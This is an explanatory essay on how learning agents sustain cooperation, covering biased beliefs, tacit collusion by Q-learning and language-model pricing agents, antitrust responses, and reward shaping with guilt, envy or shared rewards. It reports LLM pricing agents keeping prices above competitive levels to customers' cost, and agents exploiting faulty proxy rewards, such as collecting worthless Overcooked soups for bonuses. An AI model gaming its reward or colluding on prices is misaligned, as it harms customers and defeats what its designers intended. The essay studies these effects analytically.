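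In another of He and Libgober's models, players know the payoffs but misjudge each other. Two players take turns to stop or continue, for up to ten turns. Suppose each decision to continue adds 1 to their combined payoff, but if a player continues and her partner stops on the next turn, she gets 2 less than if she had stopped herself. When two accurate players meet, the first stops at once and both get 0. Biased players assume that a partner is equally likely to stop at each of his turns. If he stops only at the last of his five turns, a biased player thinks he has a 0.2 chance of stopping at each turn. On turn nine, she values continuing at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 and stopping at 4, so she continues, although he is certain to stop and leave her with 2.

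| Average payoff | Accurate partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate player | 0 | 5.5 |
| Biased player | 3 | 4.5 |

Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so they coexist, with 75 percent of people biased. Everyone then averages about 4.1. These figures assume that players continue for as long as they can in equilibrium. Biased players could also stop at once and never learn that others would have continued. In a variant where a player gets nothing if the other stops, accurate players always earn more and the bias dies out. Accurate players also need to recognize biased ones to know when to continue.

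He and Libgober also show that a learned error can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by distorting perceived payoffs. Two people each make a small or a large investment. Suppose each gets 2 if both investments are small and 2.5 if both are large. If only one is large, the large investor gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Biased people exaggerate how much the two investments reinforce each other, and they exaggerate more when they see less investment. When biased people are common, they make large investments with each other and earn 2.5, but make small ones with accurate newcomers, who earn 2. When biased people are rare, they see mostly small investments, so they exaggerate more and make large investments that others don't match, earning 0.5. The bias can therefore persist once it is common, but it cannot spread from a few people.

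Beliefs that respond to evidence can still be wrong for a while. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), firms estimate how their rivals react to price changes. If chance events move their prices together, each firm concludes that the other will follow a price rise. Both then raise prices, which seems to confirm that belief. They stop once they reach the price that maximizes joint profit. The apparent connection then fades, and prices fall back toward the Nash equilibrium.

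### Evidence from experiments

Heller and Winter cite Potters and Suetens (2009), who found significantly more cooperation in games with strategic complements than in games with strategic substitutes. This result fits the theory but does not show that the cooperators were optimistic. Palfrey and Wang (2009) asked players directly for their beliefs and found that their forecasts of their opponents were systematically biased and less accurate than those of outside observers.

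Biased forecasts are not always useful, however. In an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), people negotiating as plaintiffs predicted a different court ruling from those negotiating as defendants, and the researchers used this difference to explain why negotiations fail. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on wishful thinking in strategic decisions as limited and mixed, although its own model favors optimism.

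Heller and Winter suggest asking players to predict how their own opponent will act and how someone in the opponent's role will act against a different player. If the bias serves a strategic purpose, the second prediction should be more accurate.

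## Pricing algorithms that misestimate the value of defecting

The firm in He and Libgober's paper kept its false belief because it never tried the outputs that would have exposed it. Pricing algorithms can make a similar mistake because many of them learn about an action only by taking it. Economists have mostly studied Q-learning, a method that requires no knowledge of the game or the rival.

### How Q-learning works

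A Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but in a small share of rounds, known as the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took and leaves the others alone:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × [(1 − δ) × r + δ × M]

Here r is the payoff just received, and M is the highest of the current estimates, used as a proxy for future earnings. The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate, and δ sets how much weight future earnings get.

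Suppose Alice and Bob each use such an algorithm to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0, so each new estimate is 90 percent of the old one plus 10 percent of the latest payoff. After a long spell of cooperation, both algorithms' estimates are 3 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting. Then Alice's algorithm happens to defect.

| Round | Alice's action | Bob's action | Alice's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Bob's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
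|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.00, 2.80 | 3.00, 2.80 |
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 3.00, 3.02 | 2.70, 2.80 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 3.00, 2.82 | 2.70, 2.62 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.00, 2.82 | 2.73, 2.62 |

In round 1, Alice earns 5 and Bob earns 0. Both results make defecting look better to their algorithms, so both defect in round 2 and earn 1 each. Defecting then looks worse again, and they go back to cooperating in round 3.

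### Spontaneous coupling

At the end of this episode, Alice's algorithm estimates the value of defecting at 2.82, although defecting on Bob would earn her 5. Its estimate for cooperating comes from rounds in which Bob cooperated too, while its estimate for defecting is lowered by rounds in which Bob also defected. It never compares the two actions for the same move by Bob. Defecting earns Alice 5 rather than 3 if he cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if he defects. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between the two algorithms' estimates spontaneous coupling. The algorithms experiment independently and keep no record of each other's moves, so neither is deliberately punishing the other.

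In Banchio and Mantegazza's example, two players each have $2 to keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is the dominant action for every g in that range. With g at 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80.

They approximate learning as a smooth process with many tiny updates, and assume that both algorithms start with the same estimates. Lasting cooperation is then possible only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The limit is about 67 percent when g is 1.8, but only 18 percent when g is 1.2. Researchers typically use a rate of 10 percent or less. An algorithm that explores more tries cooperating more often while the other defects, so it learns how low the payoff is for doing so before both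 return to cooperation.

Below the limit, the starting estimates determine the outcome. Some lead to permanent defection, and others to a state in which the players cooperate at least half the time. In simulations with different starting estimates, the algorithms still moved in and out of cooperation, though unpredictably.

The effect disappears if the algorithms learn about all actions equally fast. One way to do this is to update both estimates after every round, using what each action would have earned against the other player's actual move. In the example above, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Every update would push the estimates further toward defection, and Alice's algorithm would rate defection above cooperation after a single round. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms of this kind learn the dominant action whenever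 there is one. But a firm can make such updates only if it knows the rival's price and how customers would have responded if it had charged a different price itself.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the cooperation to insufficient learning. They prove that only Nash equilibria are stochastically stable in a general class of symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Roughly, if experiments are very rare, play is at a Nash equilibrium nearly all the time in the very long run. This fits the idea that the algorithms misjudge the value of defecting, but customers may wait a long time before the algorithms correct the error.

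### A bonus for cooperating

Coupling depends on luck and on favorable starting estimates. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, a paper also titled *Learned Collusion*, asks whether players would gain by tilting their algorithms toward cooperation. The algorithm learns as before, but it cooperates whenever

Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect)

where b is a fixed bonus. Each owner chooses b once, before play begins, to maximize her own real payoff. Compte has in mind firms that test different versions of an algorithm and keep the one that earns the most.

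In the main example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. The exploration rate is 10 percent, α is 0.5 and δ is 0.95. Compte simulated 90 runs of 10,000 rounds for each pair of bonuses. Each run started with estimates that slightly favored defection.

| Alice's bonus | Bob's bonus | Rounds in which both cooperate | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
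|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 81% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

A bonus of 0.04 benefits Alice even if Bob has none, though it benefits Bob more. Among the bonuses tested, the two equilibria are for both players to choose 0.04 or for both to choose 0.06. With a bonus of 0.08, Alice's algorithm is too lenient, and Bob's algorithm learns to exploit it. In half of all rounds, she cooperates while he defects.

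The update rule shows why such small bonuses matter. If Bob always defects, Alice's estimates settle at 1 for defecting and 0.925 for cooperating. To escape mutual defection, both algorithms usually have to try cooperating in the same round, which happens by chance about once in 400 rounds. Even then, her estimate for cooperating only rises to 0.9875, so without a bonus she goes back to defecting. With a bonus of 0.04 she cooperates again in the next round, and if Bob has the same bonus, so does he. But any bonus above 0.075 exceeds the gap between 0.925 and 1, so she would keep cooperating with someone who always defects.

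The bonus distorts estimates that are already wrong. Q-learning estimates the value of an action without accounting for how the other player will react, so it leaves out the later cooperation that cooperating now can bring. Compte shows the same fault in a single learner facing a fixed machine that tends to enter a hostile state when the learner defects and to leave it when the learner cooperates. Always cooperating would earn about 1.58 per round, but ordinary Q-learning, starting from bad conditions, earned between 0.88 and 1.05 across all the learning and exploration rates Compte tried. A suitable bonus partly corrects this kind of error, so a player biased in this way may act more sensibly than one who relies on the original estimates.

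Alice's bonus can work even if Bob's algorithm does not observe it, because the algorithm responds to the payoffs that her behavior produces. Similarly, firms that react only to each other's last output can respond to a manager's secret contract. Each owner's bonus is a best response to the other's, so neither owner gains by removing their own, as long as they compare results over a long enough period.

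The exact equilibria are less certain. In runs ten times as long, the equilibrium bonuses were 0.02 and 0.04 instead of 0.04 and 0.06, and some of the payoff differences that determine them are only about 0.01. A bonus also doesn't always help its owner. When α was only 0.1, the algorithms never escaped mutual defection without a bonus, and no bonus tested helped an owner whose rival had none, although both would have earned about 1.9 with a bonus of 0.06 each. When a lone cooperator gained 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, ordinary algorithms eventually cooperated so often that the only equilibrium in long runs was no bonus.

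### Random payoffs and competing firms

Compte also let chance affect the payoffs. Each player received either 0 or 5 in each round, minus a cost if it cooperated, and cooperation made the higher amount more likely. Without bonuses, both players cooperated in 23 percent of rounds when they had the same luck but in only 8 percent when their luck was independent. Shared bad luck during mutual defection lowers both algorithms' estimates of the value of defecting at once, so they may switch to cooperating together. With independent luck, one usually switches alone and gets exploited.

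Bonuses almost eliminated this difference. In both cases, bonuses of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 were all equilibria, with average payoffs between about 1.6 and 1.9. But an owner has little reason to be the first to use a bonus. With independent luck, a bonus of 0.04 raised her payoff only from 1.12 to 1.15 if the rival had none.

In Compte's market, two firms choose among seven prices from 1.4 to 2.0, and each unit costs 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 1.4 and earn 1.97 each. If both charged 1.9, each would earn 3.53. Ordinary Q-learners spend 60 percent of the time at the Nash prices and earn about 2.25 each. Biased Q-learners add a bonus to their estimate of each price's value, equal to a small percentage of what the firm would earn if its rival charged the same price. In equilibrium both firms set this bonus at 3 percent and earn about 3 each, and once they have learned to collude,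 they most often both charge 1.8.

Owners can also choose how much their algorithms explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) proves that for a class of social dilemmas, including price competition, both owners earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff in every equilibrium. A Q-learning algorithm can cooperate with a cooperative rival but settles on defection if the rival keeps exploiting it. In simulations, owners tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly. An algorithm that explores more learns sooner that defecting is profitable and can exploit its slower rival in the meantime, so owners compete to explore more, which weakens collusion but does not end it.

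### What customers lose

When firms in a market cooperate by mistake, the result is collusion and customers pay for it, whereas the same mistake in the prisoner's dilemma harms nobody. Banchio and Mantegazza give an example in which two firms with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Customers buy a quantity equal to 3 minus the lower price, and the firms share the sales if they charge the same. Charging 0.5 is dominant, since it earns 1.25 instead of 1 when the other firm charges 2, and 0.625 instead of 0 when the other firm charges 0.5.

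If both firms charge 2 instead of 0.5, their combined profit rises by 0.75, from 1.25 to 2. The customers' gain, by the same measure as before, falls by 2.625, from 3.125 to 0.5. In Compte's market, if both firms charge 1.8 instead of 1.4, they gain about 3 in total and customers lose about 3.8.

### Learned punishment

Algorithms can also keep prices high without misjudging the value of a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello gave Q-learning algorithms a memory of recent prices. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), prices rose above the Nash level, and the algorithms punished price cuts before returning to the high price. Because punishment makes undercutting less profitable, an algorithm that learns to value undercutting less is estimating its value correctly.

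*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners trained against themselves learn a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action that did well and changes one that did badly. Dou et al. (2025) find that simulated trading algorithms learn to collude in two ways. In some markets, they learn to respond to price movements in a way that resembles punishment. In others, where rational traders could not sustain collusion through threats of punishment, the algorithms collude because of a self-confirming error in learning.

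Lee cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if the algorithms have to influence each other, but it doesn't show whether they learned to punish undercutting or misjudged its value.

Skeptics doubt that Q-learning matters much in practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two barriers: these algorithms often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. But slow learning can also hurt customers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated firms selling identical products and found that most standard algorithms eventually priced close to cost. Where neither firm's algorithm could use the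 rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, this typically took about 600,000 periods, or about 68 years at one price change per hour.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models can set prices without this kind of training. Lee reports that Fish and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit in a market with two sellers, and the agents soon charged more than the Nash price without communicating. Lee extended this to four sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. The Nash price was 1.33 and the joint monopoly price was 2.05. Over 200 periods, all-Claude markets captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many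 customers.

The seller that raises the price may not profit most. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to new undercutting only about one time in five. Like Compte's overly lenient player, it supported cooperation that mainly benefited others.

It is less clear that these models misestimate anything. Bichler and colleagues examined the notes that models wrote while setting prices. Models that could see their rivals' past prices often wrote that a price cut might lead those rivals to lower theirs later, and they sometimes rejected a cut that would have raised their immediate profit. If that is why they held back, they accounted for the repeated game better than a Q-learner does. But Bichler and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced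 the price.

Small changes in how a firm uses a model can greatly affect prices. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high, even for identical products, when they received the full price history and set a price every period. Competition drove prices close to cost when the models received only summaries of their own results and, every 25 periods, set probabilities over a range of prices. Of the changes made individually, hiding rivals' prices and replacing full histories with summaries had the largest effects.

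*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well collusion survives when sellers differ. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, and each market had two sellers except where noted in the table.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival | 7% |
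| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. Lee likewise found that mixing models from different providers did not reduce collusion on average, although markets with one seller from each provider were less collusive than the average single-model market. Collusion among language models therefore seems fragile in some respects, but buying models from different AI companies does not reliably prevent it.

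### What competition authorities can do

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and two algorithms that misjudge the value of undercutting have not agreed to anything. Compte adds that outsiders may find the biases hard to detect. Authorities are still concerned, and Keppo and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

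In the best-known US case so far, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over the sharing of information between them. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a court let a group of states continue their own case. Officials also told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that the European Commission adopted guidelines in September 2026 under which shared pricing algorithms can help show that several firms are jointly dominant. Both approaches are harder to apply to independent algorithms that never exchange data.

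Regulators could instead change the feedback that algorithms learn from. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a market designer can remove spontaneous coupling by giving algorithms enough feedback to work out what their other actions would have earned. For pricing algorithms, that feedback would usually include the rival's price. But in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, showing language models their rivals' prices helped keep prices high, so disclosing rivals' prices could lead some kinds of algorithm to compete and others to collude.

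## Learning agents given a dislike of inequality or a share in others' rewards

Compte's biased algorithms learned from real profits, and the bonus affected only their choice of action. Designers can also alter the rewards an agent learns from. In reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, an agent adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reward shaping adds terms to that reward to change how or what the agent learns. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such terms "imaginary rewards".

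### What added reward can and cannot do

Designers often add rewards only to speed up learning, but these can backfire. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for every step toward its goal may walk in circles to collect the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express a guess about how promising that state is. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives an extra reward of

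F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight the agent puts on a reward one step later. If γ is 1, an agent that walks in a circle loses on the way down exactly what it gained on the way up. For any γ below 1, the extra rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state in the long run, whatever the agent does, so its best course of action stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward can guarantee this in every task.

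*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to several agents. If the other agents' behavior is fixed, the potentials change the values of all an agent's options by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some games.

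Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one of two agents first chooses between a safe option, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents choose between two actions and get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Then they return to the start. One set of agents had potentials of 5 at the start, 10 at the risky stage, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. Another set received simple bonuses of 5 for reaching the start, 10 for the risky stage and 30 for a mismatch.

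| What the agents do | Real reward | Extra reward from potentials | Extra reward from simple bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risk and match | 10 | 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 | 15 |
| Take the risk and fail to match | −10 | 5 − 10 + 5 = 0 | 45 |
| Play safe | 9 | −5 + 0 + 5 = 0 | 5 |

Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risk and match 72 percent of the time. With the potentials, they always did. When Devlin and Kudenko moved the highest potential to the mismatch, the agents played safe, which is also an equilibrium of the original game, and never learned to match or mismatch. Only the agents with simple bonuses learned to mismatch, which gave them a perceived reward of 35 and a real one of −10.

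Potentials have this effect because adding them is equivalent to giving a Q-learning algorithm different starting estimates, as Devlin and Kudenko prove. In games with several equilibria, those estimates can determine which one the agents reach.

Babes and colleagues used potentials to shape an agent's rewards and encourage cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and agents that remember one round. They based the potentials on win-stay, lose-shift, which can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium of this game. Against an ordinary Q-learner, the shaped agent averaged at least 2.25 in three-quarters of runs, while an unshaped agent averaged at least 1.51 in the same share of runs. But the shaped agent also learned to exploit a player who always cooperated, so shaping made cooperation more likely without giving the agent a lasting preference for it.

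Win-stay, lose-shift no longer works if the reward for defecting on a cooperator is 5 instead of 4. A player who defects once gets 5 and then 1, which is the same total as two rounds of cooperation but with more of it in the first round. Babes and colleagues note that the agents would need to remember two rounds in this case.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, potential-based reward shaping cannot make cooperation an equilibrium. An agent might still cooperate because it misestimates the value of its actions, as pricing algorithms can. But if it cooperates after learning those values correctly, its rewards must define a game other than the prisoner's dilemma.

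### Guilt and envy in groups of five

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the game by making agents dislike inequality. They used a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which player i has a real reward of r_i and a perceived reward of

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

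N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players. The weight α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these dislikes to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with a β of 0.5 values defecting on a cooperator at 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it prefers to cooperate and get 3. Any β above 0.4 is enough. Envy only matters when a player cooperates with a defector, where it makes cooperating even less attractive, but it can give a player a reason to punish.

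Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents, controlled by neural networks, to collect apples worth 1 each in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, but each agent earns the most by staying to collect apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if its members pick more slowly. In both games, agents can fine each other, which reduces the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and the target's by 50.

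Since agents eat at different times, the formula compares running totals of their recent rewards. Every agent can see these totals, which fade a little at each step. Because a reward counts for many steps, even a small β can have a large effect. Suppose the totals fade by 5 percent per step and β is 0.05, the value that gave the best results. An agent that eats an apple while the others eat nothing loses 0.05 at once, 0.0475 at the next step, and eventually 1 in total, which cancels out the reward for the apple.

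Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned and the whole group collected far more apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly and envy helped much more. Envious agents fined those that picked apples too fast, which taught the fast pickers to hold back. Each fine reduced the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient", though the group still earned more than selfish agents did. They measured success by the real rewards from apples and fines, leaving out guilt and envy.

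In simpler games, these agents did give up reward for the sake of equality. With two agents in separate rooms, guilty agents sent apples to the other room even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, though they gained nothing by it.

### The timing of the added reward

Hughes and colleagues also tested delaying the added reward for guilt and envy. With the delay, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. The agents still received a penalty for inequality, but too late to connect the penalty with its cause.

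In both games, selfish behavior brings immediate rewards but does harm later, and learning algorithms have trouble linking an action to a distant result. Guilt and envy signal the harm earlier. Part of their benefit may therefore come from helping agents learn the consequences of their actions, as potentials do, and only part from changing the agents' aims. The delay test shows that timing is essential, but it cannot show how much the change of aims contributes.

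### When only some agents have the trait

A single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples in Harvest, because one agent can fine all the others. Guilt had to be widespread to work. Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since selfish agents can eat while the guilty ones clean. A clear-sighted player can exploit a deluded cooperator in the same way.

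Hughes and colleagues left open whether such traits could evolve. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), evolution sets the agents' added rewards and the agents learn how to play, as in the indirect evolutionary approach. Theory again predicts that altruism will not evolve if agents meet at random. The paper also points out that games of this kind do not normally provide honest signals of how cooperative an agent is, which limits attempts to match cooperators with each other.

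Agents that dislike inequality also need to know what rewards others receive. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents this information. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) had agents estimate each other's rewards instead. When they could see only part of the map, inequity-averse agents without memory earned nothing in a version of Cleanup, and those with memory collected about 400 apples. They misjudged how well the other agent was doing and reacted to "a gap that is not there". The most productive agents in the same test collected 2,196 apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent got none.

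Recent work also finds limits to inequity aversion. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the total reward of inequity-averse agents in Harvest rose quickly but then fell well below its peak. Agents that combined altruism with a concern for fairness learned more slowly but ended near that peak. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested a version of Harvest in which apples were worth more to some agents than to others. Inequity-averse agents did worse there than agents whose measure of fairness was adapted to such differences.

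### How much reward must agents share?

Instead of disliking inequality, agents can have a stake in each other's success. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider a contract under which each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. A player then receives

r_i′ = s r_i + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ r_j

where the sum again runs over the other players. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which the dilemma is still resolved, meaning that cooperation is dominant for everyone. A high level means that players need to share only a little.

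For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the contract gives the following payoffs.

| The player's action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 5s |
| Defect | 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s | 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5s, so s must be below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5 − 5s > 1, so s must be below 0.8. Cooperation is dominant only if both conditions hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6. At exactly 0.6, cooperating and defecting are equally good against a cooperator. A player who keeps 60 percent of her reward and gives away 40 percent values a unit of the other player's reward at two-thirds of a unit of her own. Hashidate's formula gives the same cutoff for an altruist who expects cooperation.

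Willis and colleagues use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Agents gain less by defecting under these payoffs, so the level is 0.75.

Larger groups usually have to share more. Suppose each defector gains 1, and each cooperator gives the others 3 in total, divided equally. If each player keeps a share s of her reward and splits the rest equally among the others, cooperating costs her s and brings back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). The level, the most she can keep without gaining by defecting, is therefore 3/(n + 2), which is 0.75 for two players, 0.6 for three and 0.25 for ten. But if the players form a ring and each can help only the next, they can keep more by each giving a quarter of their reward to the player who can help them. Each then keeps three-quarters, however large the ring is.

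The contract only moves real reward between players, whereas guilt and other added rewards create or destroy reward that exists only in the agent's training. Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma have good reason to sign, because they can expect 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. Willis and colleagues point out that this isn't true of every dilemma. In Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, a player who expects the other to cooperate would rather defect and keep everything.

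A designer could get the same behavior without a contract by training each agent to value the others' rewards in these proportions. At s = 1/n, each agent tries to maximize the group's total reward, and researchers have trained some language models this way. However, as with secret delegation contracts, the owner of one such agent could gain by making it selfish.

### Measuring the level in games played over time

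The self-interest level of games like Cleanup and Harvest can't be calculated from a small table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They started with one selfish agent and gradually added more. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, groups of two to four left enough apples for the crop to grow back, but groups of five to seven stripped the trees. With all seven agents in place, they gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, and looked for the largest share at which the group did about as well as at any other.

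| Share each agent keeps | Average total reward, Commons Harvest | Average total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| Estimated self-interest level | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

An agent that keeps 0.29 of its own reward receives about 0.12 of every other agent's, so one of its own apples counts as much as 2.5 of another agent's. In Clean Up, an agent keeps 0.25, so its own apple counts twice as much as another agent's. These scores measure real reward, because sharing does not change the total.

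Whether the sharing is real does matter for individual agents. Before sharing, three agents in one Clean Up group cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its whole income came from what the others shared. If the designer had only trained it to value the others' apples, the group's total could have been just as high while the cleaner got nothing.

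The estimates depend on how the agents learn. Agents that started without selfish habits also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level, though more slowly. Even with sharing, seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than one agent did alone, because they coordinated badly.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 divided among all five. Each kind grows back as the same kind, so an agent that eats green mushrooms also benefits later when others eat the new ones. Green is the better choice in the long run even for a selfish agent, so the game turned out not to be a social dilemma. Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't discover this and ate almost only red. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the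 total reward. A group can therefore do badly without any conflict of interest, because its agents have failed to learn what is good for them.

### Guilt calibrated on people

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) took the strength of an added reward from human data, whereas researchers usually choose it by trying several values. The data came from an earlier brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. The participants also regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had made it. They used this difference, 1.118, as a guilt weight.

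They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the average outcome, the agent's reward fell by the guilt weight times the shortfall.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People in the study | 48.4% |

The calibrated agents came closest to human behavior, but this is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the estimate of human guilt was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once with each weight, so chance could explain the small difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118.

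The agents were judged on how closely they resembled people, not on how much they earned. Their combined score fell from 22.7 without guilt to 18.4 with the calibrated weight, although their rewards became more equal. Mehta and Shah do not specify whether these scores subtract the guilt penalty, so part of the fall may be the penalty rather than lost reward. We should expect some lost reward, because this task is not a social dilemma. Both players face the same odds, so the option with the higher average is better on average for both. For example, suppose the safe payoff is 10 and the lottery pays 20 or 4, which averages 12. Half the time the partner gets 8 less than that average, so the expected shortfall is 4. With a guilt weight of 1.118, this lowers the lottery's value to the agent by about 4.5, to 7.5. The agent therefore chooses the safe payoff, and each player earns 2 less on average.

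### Reward programs written by a language model

Language models can now write the added rewards. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and revised reward programs for small teams of learning agents. In one task, from the video game Overcooked, a counter separates two cooks, and one has to pass ingredients to the other. The team earns a reward of 20 for delivering a soup with three onions and nothing for any other soup.

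The game's built-in bonuses are meant to help agents learn this, but they give a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All the soups were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion. This accidental fault is typical of badly chosen proxy rewards.

Urgun and Gungor gave the language model a tool for finding such faults. The tool replays recorded situations and compares the reward an agent would get for an action with the reward for standing still. It showed that the bonuses rewarded agents for picking up worthless soup, so the language model added penalties. At first, the only effect was that the agents stopped delivering anything. They began to deliver good soups after the language model also rewarded both agents for useful ingredients placed in the pot.

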